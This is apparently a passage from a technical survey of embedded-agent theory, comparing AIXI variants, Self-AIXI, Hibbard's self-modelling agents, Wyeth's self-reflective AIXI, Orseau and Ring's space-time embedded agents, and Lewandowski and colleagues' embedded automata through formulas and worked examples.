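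- In the first, both players cooperate with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and both defect with probability $\varepsilon$. Given that the agent defects, its opponent certainly defects too, so defecting is worth 1 and the agent prefers to cooperate for 3.
- In the second, both cooperate with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and with probability $\varepsilon$ the agent alone defects. Defecting is then worth 5, so the agent prefers to defect.

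As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, both series approach a forecast of certain mutual cooperation, and observing mutual cooperation can't show which series is right. Meulemans and colleagues use the first series to show that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium, a stable outcome in which every agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. For a stricter kind of equilibrium, which doesn't depend on each agent's private beliefs, they use a distribution over allowed universes that comes from outside the agents. A designer might supply this distribution, for instance by requiring all the players to run the same program.

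Beliefs about untaken actions can also support bad behaviour. For example, a robot might earn 0.2 per cycle from the left lever and be convinced that touching the right one would mean a reward of 0 forever, when the right lever actually pays 1. It never touches the right lever, so it never discovers its mistake, and its predictions about the actions it takes and the percepts it receives are all correct. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in their general setting, any collection of deterministic policies is an equilibrium of the looser kind under some set of beliefs. The same is true of decoupled agents, so coupling doesn't cause or solve this problem.

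#### Planners that use the self-model

Meulemans and colleagues also define agents that do use the self-model when they choose. A $k$-step planner maximises over its present action and the next $k-1$ actions, and uses the self-model to predict its actions after that. With $k=1$ this is Self-AIXI's rule with coupled beliefs. They explain that planning can accumulate in the self-model. Once the self-model has learned to predict an agent that looks $k$ steps ahead, planning another $k$ steps with it amounts to looking $2k$ steps ahead, and so on.

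Meulemans and colleagues disprove a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that this process leads to optimal behaviour for any reasonable class of hypotheses. They construct a computable environment and a Solomonoff prior for which a planner with a fixed $k$ never converges to its best response, even though its hypothesis class contains the true universe. The counterexample also applies to Self-AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues note that Wyeth had indicated the same failure without a rigorous proof. The counterexample relies on an unfavourable choice of universal machine, which amounts to an unfavourable prior, so a planner with a more natural prior might still do well.

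Agents whose planning horizon keeps growing avoid this failure. Their forecasts converge to the truth and their policies come arbitrarily close to the best response. But a longer horizon also means that the self-model governs fewer of the agent's planned actions. The magnet on the comparison chip, which earns the robot 0.5 at once but spoils ten pulls worth 1 each, shows why that can matter. A robot whose self-model has learned what the magnet does values the two options as follows:

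| Actions maximised over | Value of accepting | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | Refuse |
| 3 | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | 10 | Refuse |
| 10 | 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 | 10 | Refuse |
| 11 | 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 | 10 | Accept |

With a horizon of 11, the robot makes AIXI's mistake. This doesn't contradict the convergence result, which assumes that the agent performs the actions its planner selects.

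Even the one-step planner makes this assumption about its present action. Like Self-AIXI in the radioactive room, it would select the green button even if its joint model correctly predicted a 50% chance of a red press. The formalism uses one symbol, $a_t$, for both the action the planner selects and the action that enters the history. An agent could learn how often the two differ if its history recorded both, but it would then have to account for that difference when choosing what to select.

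Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, proposes nearly the reverse of this design. He also uses a Solomonoff mixture over whole histories of actions and observations, but treats the agent's actions as interventions, so the agent's beliefs change only in response to what the world does. In the fan example, the percept "fan stopped" would still raise the probability of a failing policy to 0.82, but a wrong pull would leave the probability of a broken fan at 0.5.

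Ortega's agent doesn't maximise reward either. It draws each action at random from its own forecast of what it will do, so it has no free choice that could conflict with the forecast. If the robot followed this rule literally, then after seeing the stopped fan it would expect to pull the wrong lever about 76% of the time, and would therefore do so even if its hardware were sound.

### A decoupled agent that makes the same choices

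The best response depends only on the percept forecasts $M(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$, which raises the question of whether an embedded Bayesian agent differs from an ordinary one at all. These forecasts take a history and an action and return probabilities for the next percept, as an environment does. One could therefore build a decoupled agent whose only hypothesis is the environment $\nu_M(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t):=M(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$. It would value every action as the embedded agent does and make the same choices.

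Meulemans and colleagues raise this objection themselves and accept that the construction works. They add that a more natural conversion, which splits every universe into a policy and an environment and mixes the environments, generally gives a different agent. For example, with the two universes in the account of joint AIXI, splitting gave a reward forecast of 0.5 for either action, while the joint mixture gave 0.82 for one and 0.18 for the other.

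The main reply is that the construction obscures a difference between the two agents' beliefs. The decoupled agent is certain that it is in one odd environment where its actions cause everything that follows them, whereas the embedded agent is unsure which universe it is in and can distinguish what its action causes from what its action is only evidence of.

This difference affects behaviour if the agent uses its uncertainty to explore. In Thompson sampling, an agent draws a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to the hypothesis's weight, and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent with many hypotheses about the universe will therefore try many plans, whereas the agent with one hypothesis draws the same one every time.

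They also point to the new forms of cooperation, but their own results weaken this point. In repeated games, they require decoupled agents to know that both players move at the same time, so neither move can cause the other. Without this requirement, decoupled and embedded agents can reach exactly the same equilibria of the looser kind. In one example, a decoupled agent learns to cooperate with its twin because it comes to believe that its environment copies its move. That belief is wrong about causes, since the opponent is a separate agent, but it leads to the same play under the same condition on the prior. Only the stricter equilibria still differ, because they are defined by evaluating each policy against the real causal structure or an agreed account of which agents resemble each other.

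Meulemans and colleagues consider the copying environment ad hoc and therefore harder to justify than a universe with two identical agents. Yet a simplicity prior might well favour it, since a program that returns the agent's own move is very short. The two hypotheses lead to different predictions when an accident changes one agent's move. If radiation turns one robot's "cooperate" into "defect", its opponent will also defect under the copying hypothesis, but will cooperate as usual if the universe contains two identical agents and the radiation hits only one.

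For the question of embeddedness, the objection succeeds against one of the five assumptions. The environment $\nu_M$ is a function that takes the action as input, and it reproduces every choice the best-response agent makes. The action is therefore still an input to the agent's world model when the agent chooses. The reply shows that the agent's beliefs contain more than this function, including beliefs about the agent itself, but the best response uses that additional content only through the function. The same construction works for the one-step planner if one adds a single policy that reproduces its self-model.

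### One program in the hypotheses, two in the proofs

Embedded Bayesian agents differ from AIXI in how their hypotheses represent the agent's computation. In Hutter's account of AIXI, the agent and environment are separate machines, each with its own work tape. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a universe is a single program that has one work tape and prints actions and percepts in turn. Such a program can simulate a robot's processor along with the room around it, and heat in the simulated room can flip a bit in the simulated processor. An embedded Bayesian agent can therefore consider hypotheses in which its reasoning is a physical process that other things disturb. AIXI has no such hypothesis about the process that produces its own actions.

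The proofs about behaviour cover a true universe in which the environment can influence an agent only through its percepts. To show that this universe belongs to the class, Meulemans and colleagues build it from separate programs for the agents and their shared environment, which take turns passing each other actions and percepts. The theorem about prediction, by contrast, holds for any true universe in the class, whatever produces the actions. A program that runs the planner and reverses its output whenever a magnet is in place also belongs to the class, so the agent can learn to predict its own actions in such a world. The theorems about best responses and equilibria don't apply there, because the actions no longer come from the planner alone.

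In AIXI's hypotheses, only the probabilities of the next percept can sum to less than one. Here the probabilities of the next action can too, because a universe's program may stop before printing one. Meulemans and colleagues suggest assigning the missing probability to a special symbol, which would mean that the universe, including the agent, has ceased to exist. But a robot's history ends in the same way if an anvil crushes its processor and the rest of the warehouse continues to exist.

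## When the environment changes the agent or its channels

The theorems about how embedded Bayesian agents behave assume that the agent always takes the action its planner chooses. On a real robot, heat can make the processor pick the wrong action, and a technician can swap the processor for a faster one. Two designs deal with such changes but still describe an agent that sends actions and receives percepts. Bill Hibbard's self-modelling agent learns what it gains or loses when its hardware changes, and Cole Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI learns how often its actions go wrong.

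### Why a perfect planner has no use for a faster processor

*Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (Hibbard, 2014) starts from ordinary planning:

$$v(h)=u(h)+\gamma\max_{a}v(ha),\qquad v(ha)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v(hao)$$

Here $u(h)$ is a utility between 0 and 1 that scores the history so far, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\rho$ is the agent's forecast of the next observation $o$. The agent takes a maximum at every future step, as in AIXI's formula.

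An agent that can calculate these values exactly gains nothing from more computing power. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proves a related result about an agent that may replace its own policy in every cycle. The agent never does so if it can evaluate every alternative, the environment reaches it only through observations, and it switches only for a strict improvement. A strictly better policy would have to make a better choice after some later history, but the original policy already makes the best choice after every history.

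A real agent only approximates these values, so more computing power would help it, but it can't work out how much by planning. A chess program that looks ten moves ahead would have to look twelve moves ahead to find out what a twelve-move search would choose, and the longer search would use up time in the game. The formula also can't account for damage to the agent, because it assumes that the same undamaged calculation will make every later choice.

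### Learning from past scores

Hibbard's solution is to look backwards. After each cycle, the agent goes through its history and works out how well things went after each action it took. The past value of the action in cycle $i$, as calculated in cycle $t$, is

$$ov_t(i)=\frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,u(h_j)}{1-\gamma^{\,t-i+1}}$$

where $h_j$ is the history up to the end of cycle $j$. The numerator adds up the discounted utilities that followed the action. The denominator scales this sum up to what an endless future of the same quality would give, and the agent rounds the result to one of a finite list of numbers.

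The agent then adds each past value to the observation from the same cycle, which gives an expanded history $h'_t$, and looks for the program that best explains it:

$$q_t=\arg\max_{q}\;P(h'_t\mid q)\,2^{-|q|}$$

Here $|q|$ is the program's length in bits, and $P(h'_t\mid q)$ is the probability that the program produces the recorded observations and past values when it receives the recorded actions. Finally, the agent uses this program to forecast the past value that each available action would earn, and takes the action with the highest expected value:

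$$a_{t+1}=\arg\max_{a}\;\sum_{r}r\;P\big(ov_t(t+1)=r\mid h'_t a,\,q_t\big)$$

Suppose a robot with a discount factor of 0.9 earns a utility of 0.4 in each cycle. Installing a second processor takes one cycle, in which the robot earns 0, and the robot earns 0.8 in every cycle after that. An ordinary action in a long stretch without upgrades has a past value of 0.4/0.1 = 4. The installation has a past value of 0 at first, because the only cycle on record is the installation cycle. Its past value rises to about 5.0 after two cycles at the higher rate and approaches 7.2 as the record grows. If the model learns this pattern, the robot will choose the next upgrade without having to simulate a better version of itself.

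Hibbard compares this to research by Ferreira, who found an approximate relation between a chess program's search depth and its playing strength, which lets programmers estimate how strong a deeper search would be before they build it. Benja Fallenstein described the idea similarly in an email to which Hibbard (2015) replied. If an agent's average score has gone up each time it upgraded its hardware, a model far too small to simulate the agent can still predict that another upgrade will help.

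The model is therefore fitted to the agent's past performance, and the agent's physical parts affect the model only through that performance. No term in the equations represents a processor. The model also isn't a self-model in the sense used so far, because it takes the agent's actions as inputs rather than predicting them. It does take account of the agent's later behaviour, since a past value depends on everything the agent did afterwards.

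This gives the right answer for the magnet on the comparison chip, which AIXI accepted. If engineers had put the magnet on the robot during training, the past value of accepting it would include the wrong pulls that followed. The robot would refuse the magnet next time, even if it had not learned that the magnet had changed its choices.

It may be hard for the agent to tell which action caused an improvement. In the example of the second processor, an ordinary action in the cycle just before the installation has a past value that approaches 0.4 + 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.88, almost as high as the installation's. A single upgrade is therefore weak evidence of the cause, and the agent needs several upgrades at different times.

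Hibbard plans to provide this evidence in training. At first the agent only observes, while simpler and safer agents act in its place. In the second stage, its designers force upgrades, damage and acts of self-protection on it, so it can learn how each affects its scores. It chooses its own actions only in the third stage. As with the magnet tests for AIXI, the agent learns nothing directly about damage that ends the history.

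The agent might also learn about itself by watching other machines. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, argues that the preference for short programs will lead to a model with a shared explanation for the agent's own improvements and those of other agents. A robot that had watched 500 others slow down after losing a memory chip could then expect its own scores to fall if it lost one. Hibbard doesn't prove that the learned model will contain this shared explanation.

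### Whether the model is circular

A self-model seems to need to contain the agent, including the self-model, and so on without end. Hibbard replies that there is no circularity, because an agent with limited history and resources will learn only an approximate model of itself.

His definition of past values supports this reply better than the approximation does. The agent calculates a past value by adding up utilities from completed cycles, so it never has to run a copy of itself. A program of a few hundred bits can learn that scores rise after upgrades, just as a person can learn that they make more mistakes when tired.

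A second circularity arises if the designers define utility through the agent's own model of the world, for example by asking how the people in that model would rate an outcome. The past values then depend on the utilities, which depend on the model, which the agent fits to the past values. Hibbard avoids this circularity by calculating the utilities with a model from an earlier time step.

A feedback loop remains, because the agent's choices depend on its past scores and those scores depend on its choices. If its first two upgrades failed because of a faulty cable, the agent may give upgrading a low value and never try again, so it would not discover that upgrading works after someone has replaced the cable.

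### Random actions against prediction

Other agents may have more computing power and use it to predict the agent's actions. Hibbard illustrates the danger with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they don't. If the second player can predict the first, the first loses with either choice. The first player can win half the time by tossing the coin instead.

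In his software experiments, two players played this game repeatedly, using lookup tables to learn each other's habits. A player's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one player eventually took all the resources and the other never recovered. More frequent random choices made the contest stable. Orseau and Ring similarly concluded that in some environments that can modify an agent's memory, only truly random behaviour is optimal.

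Hibbard therefore gives the agent the extra option of drawing an action at random, with the draw favouring actions that may turn out to have high values. To learn what this option is worth, the agent has to keep two versions of each entry in its history. The version it uses to value its choices says "random" and leaves out which action it drew. The version it uses to model the environment gives the action but leaves out that it was drawn at random, because the environment doesn't have that information.

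Matching pennies shows why one version is not enough. Suppose the agent has played heads a hundred times. In fifty of those games it chose heads on purpose, and it lost them all. In the other fifty it played heads because a random draw came up heads, and it won half. If it recorded only "heads", heads would seem to win a quarter of the time, even though choosing heads always loses and choosing at random wins half the time.

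This defence depends on random numbers that no other agent can see. Hibbard calls the situation of an agent with no private values "hopeless", so the design still needs a part of the agent that the environment cannot read, like the private work tape of Hutter's agent. Hibbard considers Newcomb's problem, which involves a nearly infallible predictor, irrelevant to the design of real agents.

### New sensors and actions

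AIXI's definition fixes the sets of possible actions and percepts, but Hibbard lets both grow. In each cycle the agent has a set of actions $A_i$ and a set of observations $O_i$, and a rule translates every member of the previous sets into a member of the new ones. If a robot gains a gripper, the old action "move left" might become "move left, gripper still". The agent can still learn from its old records, and its model can link the new part to better scores.

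This relaxes the third assumption in the Cartesian boundary, that the channels are fixed and reliable, but the rule only allows additions, so a lost camera has to be represented as one that always shows black. The fourth assumption, that the environment cannot alter the agent's computation, does not hold for the agent Hibbard has in mind. He acknowledges that the environment could modify the agent by means other than its observations. He doubts that anyone could prove a real agent safe from this, and recommends spending heavily on protecting it.

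### Side-channel corruption

A side channel, such as heat, is any route between an agent and its environment other than the agent's official actions and percepts. The researcher Nate Soares described a game in which an agent faces a box of ten prizes and may either take one or crack the box open by solving a very hard computational problem and take all ten. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent's computation gives off too much heat. Soares argued that AIXI cannot deal with this game because AIXI does not account for the hardware that computes it.

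Wyeth doesn't find the example convincing. If an approximation of AIXI controls which computations its hardware runs, it will learn that some of them are followed by heat and ruined prizes. If it doesn't control them, the game is close to unfair, though with experience the agent could still predict that it would heat up. He suggests a harder version, in which overheating makes the hardware take actions the agent didn't choose. AIXI could not learn to predict this, because it does not forecast its own actions.

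He represents such faults with a corruption function $f$, which gives the probability that the agent executes action $a'_t$ when it has selected $a_t$. If the agent's policy is $\pi$, an observer sees it follow the policy

$$(f\circ\pi)(a'_t\mid h_{<t})=\sum_{a_t}f(a'_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})$$

where the history contains the executed actions. Because $f$ can depend on everything that has happened so far, it can describe a fault that appears only in hot rooms, or one that begins when an anvil lands and never ends.

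Wyeth and Hutter first addressed these faults with a design now called hardened AIXI. It ignores the recorded actions and recalculates, from its percepts alone, what AIXI would have selected at each step. It then treats any difference between what it selected and what happened as an effect of the environment. The design performs as well under a computable corruption function as an ordinary AIXI would in an environment with the same corruption built in. This result assumes that the agent can always recalculate its selections correctly, which a robot with a damaged processor may be unable to do.

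### Self-reflective AIXI

Wyeth's later design predicts the faults as part of its own behaviour. It forecasts whole histories, actions included, with the reflective universal inductor, a mixture over programs that can consult a reflective oracle. It then chooses the action after which it expects the most reward:

$$\pi_S(h_{<t})\in\arg\max_{a_t}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i r_i\;\Big|\;h_{<t}a_t\Big]$$

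Here $\xi$ is the inductor and $\gamma_i$ is the discount on the reward in cycle $i$. This rule, which Wyeth calls action evidential decision theory, is Self-AIXI's one-step rule with a single mixture instead of two.

The oracle allows the agent's own policy to belong to the class it mixes over. If the environment and the corruption function are also computable with the oracle, standard theorems imply that the agent's forecasts converge to the truth along the history that occurs, including its forecasts of how often actions go wrong. To get correct values for actions the agent doesn't take, Wyeth also assumes that corruption gives every action at least some fixed positive probability in every cycle. He admits that this assumption builds in exploration without the agent having to choose it.

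Accurate forecasts don't always lead to good choices, and Wyeth distinguishes several cases.

In the first, the agent has no control because what it executes doesn't depend on what it selects, so every selection is equally good.

In the second, the noise is even. There are $n$ actions, and each action the agent didn't select has the same small probability $\delta$ of replacing the one it did. If $Q(a)$ is the value of executing action $a$, then selecting $a$ is worth

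$$(1-n\delta)\,Q(a)+\delta\sum_{b}Q(b)$$

The sum is the same whichever action the agent selects. So as long as $\delta$ is below $1/n$, the best action to select is also the best one to execute, and the agent picks it.

In the third case, a fault swaps two actions. If the newer agent wants the result of the first action, it selects the first and gets the result of the second, every time. Hardened AIXI would learn to select the second. Wyeth thinks the newer agent's choice is still fairly reasonable, because a decision theory should identify the action we want to take if we have control.

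That defence is less persuasive when some selections are riskier than others, as with the green button in the radioactive room. The noise there affects selections unevenly and leaves the agent some control. Self-reflective AIXI makes the same mistake as Self-AIXI in this case, selecting green although waiting would earn more.

Wyeth's self-trust theorem was meant to show that the agent does nearly as well as AIXI when nothing corrupts its actions. It said that in a deterministic environment, an agent that is almost certain it will keep following its own rule will act almost optimally. Wyeth has marked the proof as broken. It assumed that the agent's estimates for its later options could be unrolled into a chain of maximisations, as in AIXI's formula, but the agent may underestimate the options it doesn't expect to take. He doubts that the theorem is true as stated, but thinks a special kind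 of oracle might repair it.

If the agent reads its own source code, it may become almost certain of what it will do. It never has to divide by zero, because the inductor gives every finite history a positive probability. But Wyeth leaves open how sensible the agent's values remain when some of those probabilities are very close to zero.

Self-reflective AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it has no use for the upgrades that Hibbard's agent learns to value. Wyeth no longer believes the theory of AIXI can directly address limits on computation, because an agent with unlimited computing power would not even need a calculator or a scratchpad.

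### A brake command that makes the cart accelerate

Whether an agent can guard against a fault depends heavily on which action its history records. Suppose a delivery cart can unload at dock A, which is flooded, or at dock B, which is dry but further away. Water in the motor controller makes the cart accelerate whenever it selects "brake". Its other commands work normally. The rewards are as follows:

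- Braking at dock A is worth 1, as the cart learned before the flood.
- Accelerating at dock A causes a crash, worth −10.
- Cutting the power at dock A lets the cart roll to a slow stop, worth 0.6.
- Going to dock B is worth 0.8.

If the history records selected actions, each accident appears as "flooded dock, brake, crash". The cart learns a fact about its environment, that braking at a flooded dock is followed by a crash. If the history records executed actions, the same accident appears as "flooded dock, accelerate, crash". The cart already knows that accelerating towards a dock causes a crash, and the entry doesn't change the value it gives to braking. It learns only about its own behaviour, that it accelerates at flooded docks.

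The table shows what AIXI and self-reflective AIXI do with each record, once they have had enough accidents to learn the pattern.

| The history records | Agent | Value of heading for dock A | Route | Choice if already at dock A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected actions | AIXI | 0.6 | Dock B | Cuts the power, 0.6 |
| Selected actions | Self-reflective AIXI | 0.6 | Dock B | Cuts the power, 0.6 |
| Executed actions | AIXI | 1 | Dock A | Selects "brake", −10 |
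| Executed actions | Self-reflective AIXI | −10 | Dock B | Selects "brake", −10 |

When the record contains the actions the cart selected, the cart doesn't need to predict its own behaviour. AIXI already chooses correctly at both the fork in the road and the dock. If the fault also made "accelerate" apply the brakes, the cart would learn to select "accelerate" to stop.

When the history records the actions that were executed, an agent that predicts its own actions avoids dock A, while one that doesn't keeps crashing there. Self-prediction helps only before the cart reaches the dock. Once the cart is at the flooded dock, self-reflective AIXI assigns a probability close to 1 to accelerating, but it still selects "brake" because braking would be worth 1 if it happened.

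Neither record is better for every purpose. A cart that logs only its selections can't tell a faulty controller from an icy ramp, because in both cases it selects "brake" and crashes. The difference matters when a mechanic replaces the controller, or when the cart goes to a dry dock with water still in its electronics. A cart that logs only executed actions can tell these two apart, because it logs "brake" on the icy ramp and "accelerate" when the controller is faulty. But it also logs "accelerate" when the chip that compares its options is faulty, so it can't tell which of the two parts has failed.

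The cart could record both, with the selection as its action and a motor reading as part of the next percept. It would then learn that "brake" leads to acceleration when the controller is wet, and it could cut the power instead. A fault in the comparison chip would still look like the cart's own choice, because the selection would already be wrong when it was logged. The cart would have to predict that fault as part of its behaviour, or recalculate its past selections on hardware the fault does not affect.

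All these records are stored in the cart's memory, which water can also damage. Hibbard reports that, according to Orseau and Ring, an agent cannot in general be certain whether the environment has modified its memory. He suggests a small secure memory that the environment can neither read nor change. It would hold secret keys for authentication codes, which are short codes calculated from the stored data. The agent could use these codes to detect changes to the rest of its history. It would then have good reason to protect the secure memory, because nothing else would reveal a change to the keys.

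## Agents computed by their environment

Hibbard's agent relies on a small secure memory that the environment can neither read nor change. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring remove that protection. Their agent is a string of bits inside the environment, and the environment runs it. The agent is embedded from the first step, whether or not it ever predicts its own actions.

Orseau explained the motive in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Any intelligent program that people write will run on a computer, so the world will both contain and compute the program. He thought a theory that starts from this fact was an obvious thing to try.

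### From an outside machine to a string of bits

Orseau and Ring begin with AI researcher Shane Legg's measure of intelligence, which scores a policy by its expected reward under a simplicity prior like AIXI's. AIXI gets the highest score. But the measure doesn't account for how much computation a policy needs, and a machine built to maximise it would calculate forever without acting.

They therefore limit computation first, following Stuart Russell's work on the best program for a given computer. The agent gets a fixed number of computing steps per cycle and a fixed number of bits for its code and memory. In each cycle it outputs an action and the program it will run next, so it can improve its own code. It still runs on a separate machine that the environment cannot alter.

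The next version, the space-embedded agent, has its code and memory inside the environment. The agent proposes its next program, and the environment produces the program that runs. A technician might install the proposal unchanged, add code for a new sensor, or erase everything. The agent needs no separate channels for observations and actions, because the environment can write observations into the agent's memory and read actions from it. At this stage Orseau and Ring ignore limits on computation and assume that an outside device with unlimited computing power runs whatever code it finds.

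Unlike AIXI, a space-embedded agent can in principle predict that people will update its source code. But embedding also gives the environment access to that code, so for every agent there is an environment that gives that agent a reward of 0 forever and every other agent a reward of 1. Therefore, no reinforcement-learning agent can match all others in the long run in every environment.

The space-time-embedded agent loses the outside device too. The environment now computes the agent, and the agent gets only as much computation as the environment provides. Program, action and observation merge, so a history is a sequence of agent states $\pi_1,\pi_2,\dots$, and the best agent is

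$$\pi^*:=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t}):=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $\rho$ gives the probability that the environment produces state $\pi_t$ after the earlier states, $u$ is the utility of the sequence so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the discount. The set $\Pi^{l}$ contains the initial programs of at most $l$ bits, where $l$ is roughly how much code the programmers are willing to write. Later states may be longer than $l$ bits.

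This formula maximises only once, over the initial program, before the agent acts, whereas AIXI and Self-AIXI maximise each time they act.

### Who does the evaluating

Orseau and Ring illustrate the measure with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. Every cell changes by the same rule, based on its own state and the states of its eight neighbours. The agent starts as a square patch of cells containing a pattern they call its "heart". Utility is 1 in every step the heart survives and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart.

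Suppose the programmers are considering four patches, and they assign a 70% chance to gliders arriving from the left and a 30% chance to gliders arriving from the right. If we ignore the discount, the value of a patch is the expected number of steps its heart survives.

| Initial patch | Survival, gliders from the left | Survival, gliders from the right | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield on the left | 100 | 10 | 73 |
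| Shield on the right | 10 | 100 | 37 |
| Detects the first glider, then builds a shield | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| The same, but also forecasts its own moves | 75 | 75 | 75 |

The programmers choose the third patch. It learns where the gliders come from, but it doesn't need to represent the utility function, the two probabilities or its own heart. The programmers do all the evaluating. Orseau and Ring say that only the processes that define the initial program make genuine choices, because the environment computes everything the agent does later.

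The fourth patch has a self-model and does worse, because forecasting takes up cells and time. It might win in a world where self-prediction helped more. When an embedded agent calculates the effects of its actions, the calculation also affects the world. This seems to call for a theory of self-reference, but Orseau and Ring don't need one because they score whole programs. The best program handles self-reference only as far as doing so raises its score.

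The agent in this framework has no fixed channels, no private work tape and no computing power beyond what its environment provides. However, two of the assumptions in the Cartesian boundary reappear in the programmers' choice of initial program. Finding the best program takes far more computation than running it, and the program is a free input to $\rho$, much as AIXI's action is a free input to its world model.

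But the programmers are part of the environment, as Orseau and Ring acknowledge. If $\rho$ also predicts which program the programmers will install, conditioning on a program treats their choice as evidence about the world, and the programmers would face the same problem that Joint AIXI has with its own actions. For example, a heavily shielded patch might suggest a world full of gliders, which would lower the value of installing it.

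It can also become unclear which part of the grid is the agent. Once the patch starts interacting with its surroundings, the boundary between them may disappear, and $\pi_t$ is then whichever part of the environment the utility function depends on. If the utility function counts all the live cells on the grid, $\pi_t$ is the whole environment.

### Whether the framework assumes too little

Wyeth and Hutter grant that the final model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they are not convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it makes too few assumptions.

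Hibbard had made a similar criticism about ten years earlier. The framework assumes nothing about what the agent observes, so it can express any way of embedding an agent but provides no way to calculate $\rho$. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, objected that anyone who uses the formula must already have a $\rho$ that describes their beliefs about the environment. The formula therefore does little to explain how a reasoner inside the world should reach such beliefs, which is the problem of naturalized induction.

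A weakness of the glider example is that its ranking depends entirely on the two probabilities and the eight survival times, none of which the formula supplies. By comparison, AIXI's definition includes a prior, a rule for updating it and a rule for planning.

Orseau and Ring admitted in 2012 that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". They suggested using a universal distribution biased by everything people know about the real world, but didn't say how to construct it. They also had a more modest purpose of stating precisely what people building a general AI are trying to achieve. The objection is strong if the framework is meant to explain how an embedded agent should reason, but weaker if it is meant as a standard for comparing programs, since a standard can be correct even if nobody can yet apply it.

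Orseau and Ring do not appear to have answered Wyeth and Hutter. Leuenberger, who later used the framework, tried to fill the gap well before Wyeth and Hutter raised their objection. In *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014), he reads each $\pi_t$ as a "mind-state", an encoding of a whole brain at one moment. For $\rho$ he uses the universal prior over sequences of mind-states, updated on the present one.

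He derives that a person in mind-state $a$ should weight the utility of mind-state $b$ by $2^{-K(b\mid a)}$, up to a constant factor, where $K(b\mid a)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $b$ from $a$. A mind-state that takes 50 bits to specify from the present one gets roughly a thousand times the weight of one that takes 60.

This makes $\rho$ definite, but Leuenberger applies it to questions such as teleportation and mind-uploading, not to finding a good initial program. He also notes that almost all random programs produce strings that have nothing to do with minds, and that efficient approximations would require a new line of research. His version therefore does more to resolve Hibbard's complaint about the missing $\rho$ than Wyeth and Hutter's doubt about usefulness.

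### An automaton inside a universal computer

Another way to make the framework more informative is to say more about the environment. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that never stop learning. The big world hypothesis holds that the world is always too large for an agent to learn completely, so the agent should keep adapting instead of settling on a fixed solution. Researchers usually impose this condition by capping an agent's memory or computation, but the paper derives it from the fact that the agent is inside the environment.

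Their environments can simulate any algorithm, and every cell follows the same rule, which depends only on nearby cells. The Game of Life is one example. An embedded automaton occupies three finite sets of cells in such an environment: the inputs $X$, the internal state $\Theta$ and the outputs $Y$. Two functions describe its operation,

$$y=\pi(x;\theta),\qquad \theta'=u(x;\theta)$$

where $x$, $y$ and $\theta$ are the contents of the three sets and $\theta'$ is the next internal state. The environment's own rule carries out both functions. In 2015 Soares had listed the question of what it means for a program to "embed" an algorithm as an open problem, and this definition gives one answer for worlds made of cells.

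Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an automaton can have a well-defined interface. If the input cells are the only outside cells that can affect the internal ones within some number of steps, the automaton relates to the rest of the grid as an ordinary agent relates to an environment it only partly observes.

This interface protects the automaton much less than AIXI's interface protects AIXI. A glider about to hit the internal cells must already be in the input cells, so it counts as an input, and the damaged pattern it leaves counts as the next internal state. The definition also ties the automaton to particular cells, whereas Orseau and Ring allow an agent and its heart to move across the grid.

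#### Limited capacity

The main result is that an embedded automaton always has limited capacity, however many cells it has. An automaton with ten internal cells, each on or off, has $2^{10}=1{,}024$ states. If its input stays constant, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself. No finite automaton can check whether the brackets in a text match at every depth of nesting, but the environment can run a program that does.

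The fifth assumption in the Cartesian boundary is that the agent is computationally stronger than anything in its hypotheses. This cannot hold for an automaton whose hypotheses include the environment that runs it. The automaton is always computationally weaker than its environment, unlike agents with a reflective oracle, which are as strong as their hypotheses.

Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a goal for such agents, called interactivity. If $b$ is the agent's record of inputs and outputs, and $K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces a string, then interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

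$$\mathbb{I}_T=K(b_{t:t+T-1})-K(b_{t:t+T-1}\mid b_{0:t-1})$$

Interactivity is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from the past. It is close to zero for an agent that always does the same thing or acts at random. By a theorem, the highest interactivity an agent can reach grows with its capacity $C$ and lies between $\alpha C$ and $C$ for some fraction $\alpha$, up to an additive constant.

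The proof of the upper limit has a weak step, because it treats the automaton as the source of all its behaviour, although $b$ includes the inputs. For example, a relay with one memory cell could copy each input bit to its output in an environment that sends the same random 1,000-bit string twice. Its behaviour during the second pass would take about 1,000 bits to describe from scratch but very few given the first pass. The relay's interactivity would be about 1,000 bits, even though it has almost no capacity. The upper limit seems to need the further condition that the inputs add no complexity of their own.

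#### An experiment without an environment

Their experiment meets that condition because the agent observes only its own last action, a list of 1,000 numbers. A linear predictor learns to forecast the agent's future actions. The policy is trained to choose actions that a frozen copy of this predictor would get wrong over the next ten steps, but that a copy that keeps learning would get right.

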